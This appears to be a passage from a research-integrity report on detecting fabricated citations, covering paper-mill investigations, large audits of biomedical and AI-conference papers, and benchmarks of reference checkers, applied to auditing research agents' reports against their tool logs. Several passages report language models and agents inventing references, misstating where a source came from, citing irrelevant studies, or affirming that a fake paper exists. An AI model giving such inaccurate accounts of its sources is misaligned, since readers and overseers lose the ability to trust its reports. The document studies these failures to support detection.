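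In July 2024 the Problematic Paper Screener flagged tortured phrases in an article in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. Cristian Consonni, who reported the case, noticed that the article was three months old and had 237 citations. Most of them came from the same journal, but Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, checked the citing papers and found that they did not contain those citations.

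When a publisher registers a paper's DOI with Crossref, it can also deposit the paper's reference list, and services that count citations use these lists. Besançon and colleagues found 2,782 records in which someone had added extra references to the end of the deposited list. There were at least 80,205 of these "sneaked references", about 29 per record, all to articles in the same journal. One article gained 6,059 citations this way.

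They compared three ways of detecting the insertions:

- Extract the reference list from the PDF, find its last entry in the registered list, and treat whatever follows as inserted.
- Search the full text of the PDF for each registered reference, and flag the reference if the closest passage scores below 60 out of 100 for similarity.
- Compare the lengths of the two lists.

Searching for the last entry and searching the full text gave the same count for 2,953 of 3,186 papers, and their totals differed by less than 1%. Comparing lengths overcounted by 7%, and for one paper it was off by 465 references. The errors usually came from PDF-reading software, which drops some references and occasionally mistakes an author's biography for one. The last-entry method also assumes that insertions come at the end, which was true of this journal but may not be true of others. The last-entry and full-text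 methods both fail if the publisher deposits DOIs without the text of the references.

Of the methods for investigating paper mills, comparing a paper's references with its metadata suits agents best, because it checks whether two records agree and doesn't require working out a motive. For an agent, the two records are the report's reference list and the tool log. A reference is suspect if it appears in the report but not in the log, which is the reverse of a sneaked reference, which appears in the metadata but not in the paper.

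Comparing the number of references with the number of pages an agent opened can also miss problems. If an agent opened 40 pages and listed 40 references, three of the references might match no page it opened, while three of the pages went uncited. Only matching them one by one would show this. Even then, a reference without a log entry isn't necessarily fabricated. The agent may have recalled a real paper correctly, in which case only the claim about where the reference came from is false.

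Besançon and colleagues also see no reason to hold the people who wrote the most-cited article responsible for its extra citations. Researchers whose citation counts rise may have done nothing to cause it, even though they are the obvious suspects.

### Bought co-authors

People who buy places on the same manuscript usually have no other connection, and Porter and McIntosh use this to find them. Ordinary co-authors tend to know each other. A student publishes with a supervisor, the supervisor publishes with colleagues, and after a few years most people in the group have written with most of the others. Someone who repeatedly buys authorship gets a new set of strangers as co-authors each time.

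Porter and McIntosh measure the difference with the clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among a researcher's co-authors that actually exist:

clustering coefficient = pairs of co-authors who have shared a paper / all possible pairs of co-authors

A researcher with four papers, each written with three new people, has 12 co-authors. They form 66 possible pairs, of which only 12 (three for each paper) have published together, so the coefficient is 0.18. In a research group of the same size where 40 pairs have published together, it would be 0.61. Porter and McIntosh look for low values among people who published a lot within a few years of their first paper, and for links among those people, who repeatedly appear together on sold manuscripts. They also expect long author lists, because each extra name is another sale. An earlier investigation of a Russian mill found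 an average of 3.9 authors per paper, compared with 2.6 in the discipline as a whole.

Researchers in the identified networks were connected to 37% of the papers that two of the Problematic Paper Screener's methods had flagged. This overlap is statistically significant, which is reassuring because the network method ignores the text and the Screener's two methods depend on it. The other 63% of the flagged papers had no such connection, so neither approach is enough alone.

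This measure flags some honest people. Statisticians have scattered co-authors because they help many different teams, and the method works badly in particle physics, where one paper can have hundreds of authors. A lead author can also sell a place on a genuine paper without telling the other authors. Porter and McIntosh therefore want a person to investigate each case before anyone faces consequences.

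None of this applies to a research agent, which doesn't buy co-authors or need a promotion. Checking whether the people named in a suspect reference have ever published together can also miss a fabrication. The fabricated review of single-session mental health treatments would have passed that test, because its supposed authors had published together.

### Citation clusters

Candal-Pedreira and colleagues studied 416 mill papers that journals retracted in 2022, typically more than three years after publication. They collected 14,411 references in those papers and 8,479 citations to them, then checked which of the linked papers had also been retracted. Of these links, 473 involved other papers retracted as mill products. About two in five of the 416 papers cited, or were cited by, another retracted paper. When the researchers mapped only the retracted papers, three clusters stood out, with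 53, 48 and 44 papers that cited one another.

A second map also included unretracted papers and produced one cluster of 2,530. This cluster is much weaker evidence, because papers on the same branch of oncology will be connected through the well-known work they all cite. The method also depends on retractions, so it works best on mills that somebody has already caught.

Irrelevant references can also lead investigators to a scheme. *The Scientist* reports that Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, looked up a publication that had recently cited her and found a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The six listed authors did not exist. Many of the references had nothing to do with the topic, and several pointed to the same few researchers. Liebel examined one conference paper that benefited from the scheme. Of its 91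 citations, 87 came from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were fakes on a single server, SSRN, and he quickly found the originals by searching for technical terms that a language model would be unlikely to change.

The researcher with the most to gain denied involvement and said he had reported the fakes himself. SSRN has since removed all 15. Liebel and Baltes acknowledge that someone could use the same trick to discredit a colleague, so a raised citation count doesn't prove who was responsible.

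Who benefits from a fabricated citation is an even worse guide to why it was made when the writer is a language model. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined apparently invented references whose listed authors matched real people. Those people had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than people listed as authors on comparable genuine references. If a paper mill's output showed this pattern, the mill might be citing its customers, but a language model more likely produces it because famous names appear more often in its training text.

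Checking relevance does carry over to agents, because it tests whether the source supports the sentence, regardless of why it was cited. One of Jeong's agents cited an eye study for the efficacy of a vaccine. In a mill paper, that citation might lead an investigator to ask who had paid for it, but from an agent it shows only that the source doesn't support the claim.

### Copied archives and backdated papers

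A hijacked journal is a website that uses the name and registration number of a real journal and charges authors to publish on it. A new one needs back issues to look established. Abalkina (2021) started from a clone of a German journal, *Waffen- und Kostümkunde*, in *Detecting a network of hijacked journals by its archive*. The site seemed to have opened around 2020, but its archive went back to 2014. She wrote to ten authors listed there, and the two who replied had not submitted anything. The clone had copied their papers from elsewhere, and a search for the titles led to more clones that used the same papers as filler.

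Abalkina then automated the search with a script that collected article titles from each fake archive and looked them up on Google. She inspected the websites that kept reappearing in the results, and each new clone supplied more titles to search. After 57,051 searches, she had found 62 web addresses for 57 hijacked journals and had predicted two clones before they opened.

The method works because fraudsters reuse text to save money, and they don't change the titles. It is therefore best at finding sites run by the same people. Language models make new filler text almost free, which weakens the method considerably.

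Searching for a network this way wouldn't work well on references an agent has invented, since models tend to make up different ones each time. Looking up a single title is still worthwhile and is the basis of most existence checks. But Abalkina's clones show that a lookup can mislead, because a title that appears on a website with a volume and a year may still be a copy. An agent that cites the copy in good faith will give the wrong journal and date.

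A copy can also be dated earlier than its original. PaperCheck's *The Paper That Was "Published" Before It Existed*, a company blog post, describes a reworded copy dated a year before the real paper, with listed authors nobody could trace. The copy cited sources from a year after its supposed publication date. No software caught this, but a researcher happened to read both papers in the same week. The post withholds all the names, so outsiders can't verify the case, but the reasoning holds either way, since a paper can't cite a finished work that didn't exist when the paper was published.

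Contradictory dates are as useful for detecting bad references in an agent's work as in published papers, but they suggest something different about the writer. A fraudster backdates a paper to claim priority, while a model may have misremembered the year.

| Method | What the investigator looks for | Use on a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tortured phrases | Wording that no expert would choose | Phrase lists, no; typical habits of invented references, as a reason to check further |
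| Hidden metadata references | References in one record but missing from another | Yes, with the tool log as the other record |
| Sold authorship | Co-authors who have no other connection | No |
| Citation clusters | Papers that cite one another or the same few people | Only the check that a source is relevant |
| Copied archives | The same titles on several websites | Title search, yes; search for a network, no |
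| Backdated copies | Dates that contradict each other | Yes, though the cause may be innocent |

### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and others published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They used papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, this gave them 2,471,758 papers and 125.6 million references. They kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier and dropped the other 23%.

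Suppose one of these papers cited the invented article by Hallberg and Osei with a PubMed identifier that belongs to a study of kidney stones. Under the procedure described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the program would look up the identifier and find that the record didn't match the reference. The mismatch alone proves little, because people mistype numbers. After applying several filters to remove false alarms, the program would search PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the article. It would record a reference error if it found "Citation drift in automated literature reviews" under another number, and a fabricated reference if none of the four had it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to separate real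 fabrications from formatting differences such as abbreviated titles.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The twelvefold rise reported in the press is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The share of papers containing them rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

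The precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flags are probably wrong. That precision is impressive when only about one reference in 24,000 was flagged, and much of it must be due to the filters. But the team didn't measure recall, as Practical Neurology points out. Recall was probably low, because the program could only examine references with a PubMed identifier and would have missed any invented reference without one.

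Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references. But in a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Review articles had a rate 57% higher than other papers, perhaps because they cite more sources.

Topaz's team also found what looked like the work of a paper mill. Two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. The pattern of authorship is suspicious because two people covered so many subjects in a year, but any one of the references, by itself, could have come from a careless author using a chatbot.

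### Counting the excess over a baseline

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN, mostly for the social sciences and law) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. After several rounds of searching and cleaning, a small share of the cited titles still matched no known work.

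At that point the *Lancet* team would have called a reference fabricated. Zhao and colleagues don't, because many unmatched references are real. Some come from obscure sources, and others have titles that the software misread. Their solution is to look at the years before people used language models to write papers. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they take that level as the ordinary error rate and treat only the later excess as invented:

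invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

Some made-up numbers show what this can and can't establish. Suppose 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now. In a set of 10,000 recent references, 140 match nothing. About 100 of those would have gone unmatched anyway, which leaves 40 that are probably inventions. The estimate of 40 can be quite accurate even if nobody can say which 40 they are. For any one of the 140, the chance that it is an invention is

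40/140 ≈ 29%

so anyone who accused an author because of a single failed match would be wrong 71% of the time. The researchers say as much themselves and use the term "hallucinated citations" only for the estimated excess, never as a verdict on a particular reference.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. From these trends, the study estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025. Its data stop in August, so the annual total assumes that the trend continued. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, which was sampled rather than searched in full.

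The estimated excess of unmatched citations depends on the baseline rate of ordinary matching failures. That rate could rise without any fabrication if researchers began to cite more material that databases don't cover, such as datasets, blog posts or very recent preprints. In PubMed Central, an increase of just 0.1 percentage points in ordinary failures would account for more than a third of the excess. But the rise appeared in four collections that cover different fields and use different software to read references, which is evidence against this explanation. The rise was also larger in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (r = 0.441), and in the individual papers that showed them. A correlation of that size could have other causes, but it seems unlikely that database coverage worsened most for those same papers.

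Zhao and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound, and it does miss some fabrications because they accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. Elsevier's much-cited template reference would pass this test, as would any fabrication that enough people copy. The researchers also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that papers cite but that lead to no publication.

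The two audits' rates for biomedical papers are hard to reconcile. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or around 0.013% of references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues found an excess of 0.27% in PubMed Central in August of that year, some twenty times as high. The *Lancet* team's identifier requirement probably explains much of the gap, since it excluded the references most likely to be invented. Some of the excess may also be real works that could not be matched. The *Lancet* figure is better seen as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as an estimate that depends on its baseline.

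Both audits found the steepest rise from about mid-2024, well after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Publication delays of 100 to 200 days, the explanation Topaz's team gives, don't fully account for the lag. A 200-day delay after late 2022 leads only to mid-2023, and preprints, which appear almost at once, show the same late rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools may be the cause, including AI search and research assistants that collect citations automatically. If they are right, agents are already responsible for some of the increase. Neither audit recorded which tools authors used, so this explanation is only a guess based on timing.

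### Thinly spread or concentrated?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the increase in unmatched references is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other collections show the same pattern, though SSRN also had a noticeable rise in papers with a high proportion of unmatched references.

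İlter seems to find the opposite. In a re-audit of 50 survey papers about AI, all 13 fabricated references were in four papers, and 11 were in two of those. İlter concludes that such problems cluster within papers.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. The worst paper in İlter's audit had seven fabrications among 336 references, and the next had four among 194. Both come to about 2%, so Zhao and colleagues would count them as lightly affected. Most papers have no fabrications, and nearly all the references are real even in the minority that have some. This is what one would expect if authors accept a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them. It also makes dishonesty hard to infer from the number of fabrications, because a careless author and a dishonest one could easily produce the same two bad references in a list of a hundred.

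### Audits of computer science conferences

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers that cited at least one title with no close match. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed fabricated references in 295, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They regard this count as a minimum because they searched mainly references that mentioned arXiv or this family of conferences. Their definition of a fabricated reference also includes some that resemble a real paper but get at least two key details wrong.

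Nine in ten flagged papers turned out to have no confirmed fabrication. The number of flags in a paper made a great difference:

| Unmatched titles in the paper | Papers | Share with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 91 | 40.7% |
| 4 | 28 | 60.7% |

If flags were independent and each had a 5.5% chance of being right, four flags would give only about a 20% chance of at least one fabrication. The actual figure is three times as high, so several flags together are stronger evidence than independent flags would be. A checker should therefore look at an agent's whole reference list, and ideally at many of its reports, before anyone draws a conclusion from one failed search.

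*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) scanned accepted papers from three machine learning conferences and a security conference. A reference failed only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, not if just the year or venue differed. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed, but in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely failures. Award-winning papers also had likely failures.

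Those rates are consistent with chance. If 0.7% of references were bad and fell at random into lists of 50, about 5% of papers would have two or more. Chance wouldn't explain the papers with five or more bad references, because it would produce only about one in every 30,000 papers. Something about those papers, or how their authors worked, must have been different.

Fabricated references also appear in smaller fields. *Testing Our Foundations* identifies 30 of them in 14 computing education papers, all from 2025 and 2026. Most of the suspicious references in that study turned out to be harmless variants or metadata mismatches.

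Editors and reviewers don't stop most invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions. They also estimated that arXiv's moderators, who don't routinely check references, let through 78.8% of the invented references submitted to the site.

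### Who invented the reference, and why

Auditors start with a finished paper, so they can show that a cited work is missing but not how it came to be cited. Topaz's team lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes but can't tell which is responsible. Naddaf and Quill likewise found it unclear how much of the problem comes from paper mills.

Fabricated citations don't always involve a language model. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but they searched that conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. The citing paper appeared at a conference held before ChatGPT was released later that year, so ChatGPT can't have produced the reference. Nobody has explained where it came from.

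The author may also have copied the reference from a trusted database. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", listed under a conference that never published it, and at least two papers cite it. An author who looked it up there would have been reasonably careful. An agent that collects its references from such a database could pick up the same entry, and its log would show an honest search that returned a false result. For this reason, Sakai and colleagues argue that a false reference does not prove that the author used AI or committed misconduct.

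Investigators could learn more by asking the authors, but this seldom happens. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. One exception is the dental journal article that cited Cabanac for a paper he didn't recognise. According to Naddaf and Quill, a co-author said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference in corrupted form and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it. The co-author's explanation is plausible, but a dishonest author could give the same one.

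A record made during the work helps explain an error found later. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have documented exactly where an error entered a manuscript, for example through a translation tool, and shown that the rest was sound. A research agent's tool log can serve the same purpose.

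## Checking that a cited work exists

An existence check tests a suspicious reference by searching bibliographic databases, identifiers or web archives for the work. The large audits of published papers each checked around a hundred million references this way. Russinovich and colleagues' scan of a whole conference cost only about four cents per paper, but working out what a failed search means is harder than running the search.

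### From a line of text to a result

Checkers differ in their details, but most begin with quick, precise lookups and move on to slower, broader ones. A careful version has five steps:

1. Split the reference into its parts: authors, title, journal, year, pages and any identifier.
2. Look up the DOI or arXiv number, if there is one, and compare the title and authors in the record with those in the reference. If they agree, stop and return "found". If they don't, make a note of it and continue, because the work may exist under another number.
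3. Search several databases by title, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and compare the authors of the closest matches.
4. If no database has the work, search the web. Accept a page that holds the work or the publisher's record of it, but not a page that merely cites it.
5. Return one of four results. "Found" means that a record agrees on title and authors. "Mismatch" means that the identifier leads to another work, or that a real work resembles the reference but differs in title or authors. "Not found" means that every lookup finished and nothing came close. "Undecided" means that a lookup failed, the text was too damaged to search, or databases don't cover that kind of source.

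The DOI for the invented article by Hallberg and Osei would not resolve, and searches of the databases and the web would find nothing under its title, so the result would be "not found". The search stops at the first good match, so fabricated references take the longest to check.

Many checkers label every reference real or fake, with no category for undecided cases. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a checker that has such a category and divides the parsing, searching and judging among several AI agents. The test included 271 references to real papers, each with a detail that no source could confirm or refute, such as an author's nickname or a page range that no database lists. GPT-5.5, given the same categories, labeled 174 of them fabricated.

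### How similar two titles must be

A cited title often differs a little from the database's version, because people make typing errors and software misreads hyphens. Checkers therefore measure similarity, usually by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance). This is the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

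similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer title)

CiteVerifier, the checker that Xu and colleagues built for *GhostCite*, accepts a reference if its best match scores above 0.9. The AugMix paper, which 16 conference papers cite under the same wrong title, makes a good example:

- Cited title: AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift
- Real title: AugMix: A simple data processing method to improve robustness and uncertainty

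Ignoring spaces, capitals and punctuation, both titles happen to have 66 characters. Correcting the wrong one takes 14 insertions ("dataprocessing") and 14 deletions ("underdatashift"), so

similarity = 1 − 28/66 ≈ 0.58

That is far below 0.9, so CiteVerifier flags the reference. The flag is reasonable because the title is wrong, but the cited paper exists.

A fabricated title can also score too high. "Citation shift in automated literature reviews" differs from Hallberg and Osei's title in two of 41 letters, which gives a similarity of 0.95. If their article were real, the fabricated one would pass as theirs. To prevent this, İlter also requires every substantial word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

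Xu and colleagues support their threshold by reporting that only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that language models generated. The threshold separates the two groups fairly well, but published papers contain so many good references that it still raises many false alarms. Among 2.2 million references in conference papers, CiteVerifier flagged 2,530, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 136 were real works with wrong details. Nobody could trace the other 603, which were fewer than one in four of the flagged references.

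The number of bad references that CiteVerifier missed is much less certain. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found nothing wrong. But that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 bad references among 2.2 million.

Because CiteVerifier compares only titles, it would also accept a reference shown in *Testing Our Foundations*. The reference gives the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credits it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are prominent in the field and didn't write it. Of the 30 hallucinated references in that study, 17 were mixed references with a real title, and all 17 had at least some invented authors.

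CheckIfExist, Abbonato's tool, does compare authors. If the title similarity is above 80% and the author similarity is below 90%, it calculates

confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

The reference to the code-generation paper has exactly the right title but no correct authors, so it would score 100 − 50 = 50 before further deductions for names that appear to be invented.

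Comparing authors is of limited help. İlter's re-audit of 50 survey papers found 67 references with a similar or identical title to a real work but different authors, and only four of these were fabricated. It also found nine mixed references. Five of them had titles so altered that a search no longer led to the real work, which left no authors to compare, and these were found only because somebody read the entries.

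### A DOI that works may lead to another paper

A working DOI has been registered, but it may belong to a different work from the one cited. İlter found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier in the survey papers, and in 30 cases the identifier led to a different work. A program that tested only whether the identifier worked would have accepted all 30.

A citation can also have the right identifier but other wrong details, such as the invented authors in the reference to the Self-Refine paper, so a program has to compare the rest of the record too.

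Failed lookups can also be misleading. The publisher ACM displays some identifiers beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but they aren't registered and never work, so a reference to a real paper can include one. Hallberg and Osei's DOI has the same prefix, so its failure alone would prove very little. Authors also rename preprints. The arXiv lookup service gives only the latest title, so İlter also compares the cited title with that of the first version.

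### Why "not found" is not proof

İlter's first attempt shows that a citation check can greatly overstate fabrication. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 survey papers were "phantoms" that led nowhere. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, the corrected version, from November, put the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%.

Most of the error came from extracting references from PDFs. The software lost the spaces between words, so a DOI could run into the web address printed after it and fail to resolve. This explained 116 of the 154 identifiers the program had labelled broken. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, 208 matched no reference at all and were probably scraps of tables and captions, and another 652 were real works, correctly cited. None of the 939 was fabricated. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, and three of those contained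 nine of the 13 references that really were fabricated.

The corrected audit reads the files from which the authors produced their papers, and it still has plenty of failed searches. After a second round of searching, 138 references had no match:

| What the reference turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Blog post, technical report, thesis or similar | 57 |
| Real work that İlter located | 43 |
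| Real work that the databases did not list | 13 |
| Real work with a damaged entry | 13 |
| Fabricated or mixed reference | 7 |
| Real work with an altered title or author | 2 |
| Unresolved | 3 |

So even after two careful searches, only about one in twenty references marked "not found" was fabricated or mixed. *Testing Our Foundations* found a similar rate, with 464 suspicious references and 30 confirmed hallucinations.

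Gaps in the databases cause some of these failures. According to Abbonato, Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine. OpenAlex has the broadest coverage, including non-English work, but its records vary in quality. Books, reports and very recent preprints can be missing from all three.

Errors in the records are another cause. *Testing Our Foundations* hand-checked 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In the largest category, with 229 references, the published paper was correct but the publisher's copy of the reference was wrong. Special characters often caused the error, as when "Chesñevar" became "Ches nevar".

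Preparing the references more carefully removes many of the false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues first searched for the references in their four collections, 4.9% had no match. Setting aside non-academic sources lowered this to 2.33%, and extracting the remaining titles again lowered it to 1.54%. These two steps removed about two thirds of the original failures before the researchers tried another database, Google Scholar.

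Citations in an agent's report are probably harder to check than those in a journal article, because agents cite so many web pages, company reports and recent preprints. A checker designed for journal articles should return "undecided" for most of these sources.

### Works that exist only as citations

A search can also return an entry for a work that doesn't exist. Google Scholar counts citations by matching the references in each paper to works in its index. When it can't match a reference, aarontay explains, it may create a new entry from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". The entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it has a citation count and looks much like a real paper to a hurried reader.

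These entries let Google Scholar count citations to real works such as books that exist only in print, and aarontay's own blog posts have them. But a fabricated reference can also acquire one. aarontay describes a nonexistent education paper with 43 citations, some of them from articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page on another journal's site that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised that the paper was fake, depending on the prompt.

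Planting such evidence isn't difficult. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers invented an author, had ChatGPT write 20 articles that cited one another, and uploaded them to three preprint servers. Google Scholar indexed the articles and credited the citations to the fictitious author. Some of the citations stayed in the count after one of the servers, Authorea, had removed the articles.

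Researchers disagree about what these entries prove. Xu and colleagues classified the untraceable 2018 hardware security article as a ghost, but Zhao and colleagues, who accept a title that several papers have cited, would probably count it as real. "Undecided" seems the safer result, because the entry shows only that people have cited something under that title. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such entries, so they are better for existence checks. However, loose matching can still attach a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title.

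Developers can prevent many fabricated citations by never letting the model write a reference. In the design that aarontay describes, each passage the search tool retrieves carries a unique code, and the model cites only the code. An ordinary program then confirms that the code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the full reference from the database, so the model cannot invent a title or a co-author. The model can still misrepresent the source. The method is also much harder to apply to the open web than to a fixed collection of papers.

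### Five checkers on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 good. Their counts give the following rates:

| Checker | Problematic references caught | Good references wrongly flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
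|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 97.0% | 47.1% | 50.7% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 93.9% | 47.7% | 47.9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 87.9% | 50.9% | 39.4% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 74.6% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 54.5% | 47.4% | 28.2% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. Flagging all 104 references would give 100% recall and 31.7% precision. HalRef's precision was slightly lower than that, so on this test a reference it flagged was no more likely to be problematic than one picked at random. Hallucinator came closest to a reasonable balance between recall and precision, but half of its flags were wrong.

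CheckIfExist's published procedure could cause false alarms. When a match is doubtful, the program compares the authors listed by Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and treats any name that isn't in all three as possibly fabricated. If one database returns nothing for a real paper, the procedure would flag every author. The program itself may handle this case better than the published procedure does.

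HalluCiteChecker's recall may be low partly because it was designed to find citations to works that don't exist (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), while Badalova and Mayr also counted real works cited with the wrong authors, venue, DOI or publication status as problematic. Some of the 15 references that HalluCiteChecker missed may have been real works with such errors.

The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single document. Even if the references were independent, the 95% confidence interval for RefChecker's false positive rate would run from about 39% to 62%. References from the same document tend to share a format and a subject, so the real uncertainty is larger.

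There is also good reason to doubt that RefChecker usually performs this badly. Russinovich and colleagues used it for their scan of conference papers and usually found failure rates of under 1%, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged half of all good references. Their count left out the smaller errors and warnings that RefChecker can report. Its false positive rate must depend heavily on its settings and on which messages count as a flag.

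### Why other tests report much better results

Shi and colleagues report that their checker, CiteAudit, was right about 94.9% of references from real manuscripts. Li and colleagues report 97.55% for CiteTracer on references they created by altering real ones. Both checkers may well be better than the five above, but Badalova and Mayr tested neither, and a checker's results can change enormously from one test set to another:

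| Checker | Test set | Bad references caught | Good references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Altered copies of real references | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| CiteAudit | References from manuscripts | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Altered copies (the same set as CiteAudit) | 91.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | References from manuscripts (the same set as CiteAudit) | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| CiteTracer | Copies with one altered field | 99.8% | 3.3% |
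| CiteTracer | Known fabrications from rejected submissions | 97.1% | No good references in the set |
| Hallucinator | Copies with one altered field | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr's three documents | 87.9% | 39.4% |

GPT-5.2 went from no false alarms to flagging nearly half of the good references. Hallucinator appeared to raise few false alarms but miss most fabricated references on one test, and to catch most of them on the other while raising many false alarms.

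Much of the change in Hallucinator's recall comes from differences in what counts as a bad reference. Each bad reference in Li and colleagues' set has exactly one wrong field, such as the year or the DOI. Hallucinator bases its result on the title and authors, and only 398 of the 1,156 bad references had an error in either, so it could hardly have caught more than about a third. Real fabrications usually have several types of error. Those that CiteTracer caught in rejected conference submissions averaged 2.24 types each.

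The good references in the test also differ from those in real reference lists, which contain books, reports and half-remembered workshop papers. Li and colleagues took theirs from bibliographic databases, mainly Crossref and the computer science index DBLP, and preferred the most complete records. CiteTracer searches many of the same databases, starting with a stored copy of DBLP, so it should have little trouble finding these references.

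Hallucinator's results also depend on file format. Its 3.0% false positive rate comes from BibTeX files, which store the title, authors and other fields separately. When Li and colleagues gave it PDFs of the same references, the rate rose to 17.1%, and the tool returned no result for about a third of the references.

Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72.4% of the bad references in both the altered set and the set from manuscripts. But that comparison leaves out the good references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17.4% in the altered set and 47.0% in the manuscript set. The altered set is therefore a poor guide to false alarms on manuscripts.

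CiteAudit's 5.2% on the references from manuscripts is impressive beside those figures. But the team that built the checker also built and labelled the test, and the reported results have changed between versions. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported that CiteAudit caught all 467 bad references and wrongly flagged 100 good ones. In the current paper, it caught 444 and wrongly flagged 149.

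Some tests contain no genuine references, so they measure a checker's recall but not its precision. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker on the website AtomGPT that flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from a 2025 conference, but a program that flagged every reference would have caught all 100. CiteTracer's test on rejected submissions has the same limitation.

Asking language models to judge references has also produced contradictory results. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with web search 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 accepted 93.6% of the valid references and caught 96.7% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but its valid references were also easier, so the improvement is hard to measure.

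### How much a flag proves

The chance that a flagged reference is fabricated also depends on how common fabrication is. Suppose agents have written 1,000 references, 50 of them fabricated, and RefChecker has the error rates from Badalova and Mayr's test:

- True flags: 50 × 32/33 ≈ 48
- False flags: 950 × 36/71 ≈ 482
- Precision: 48/(48 + 482) ≈ 9%

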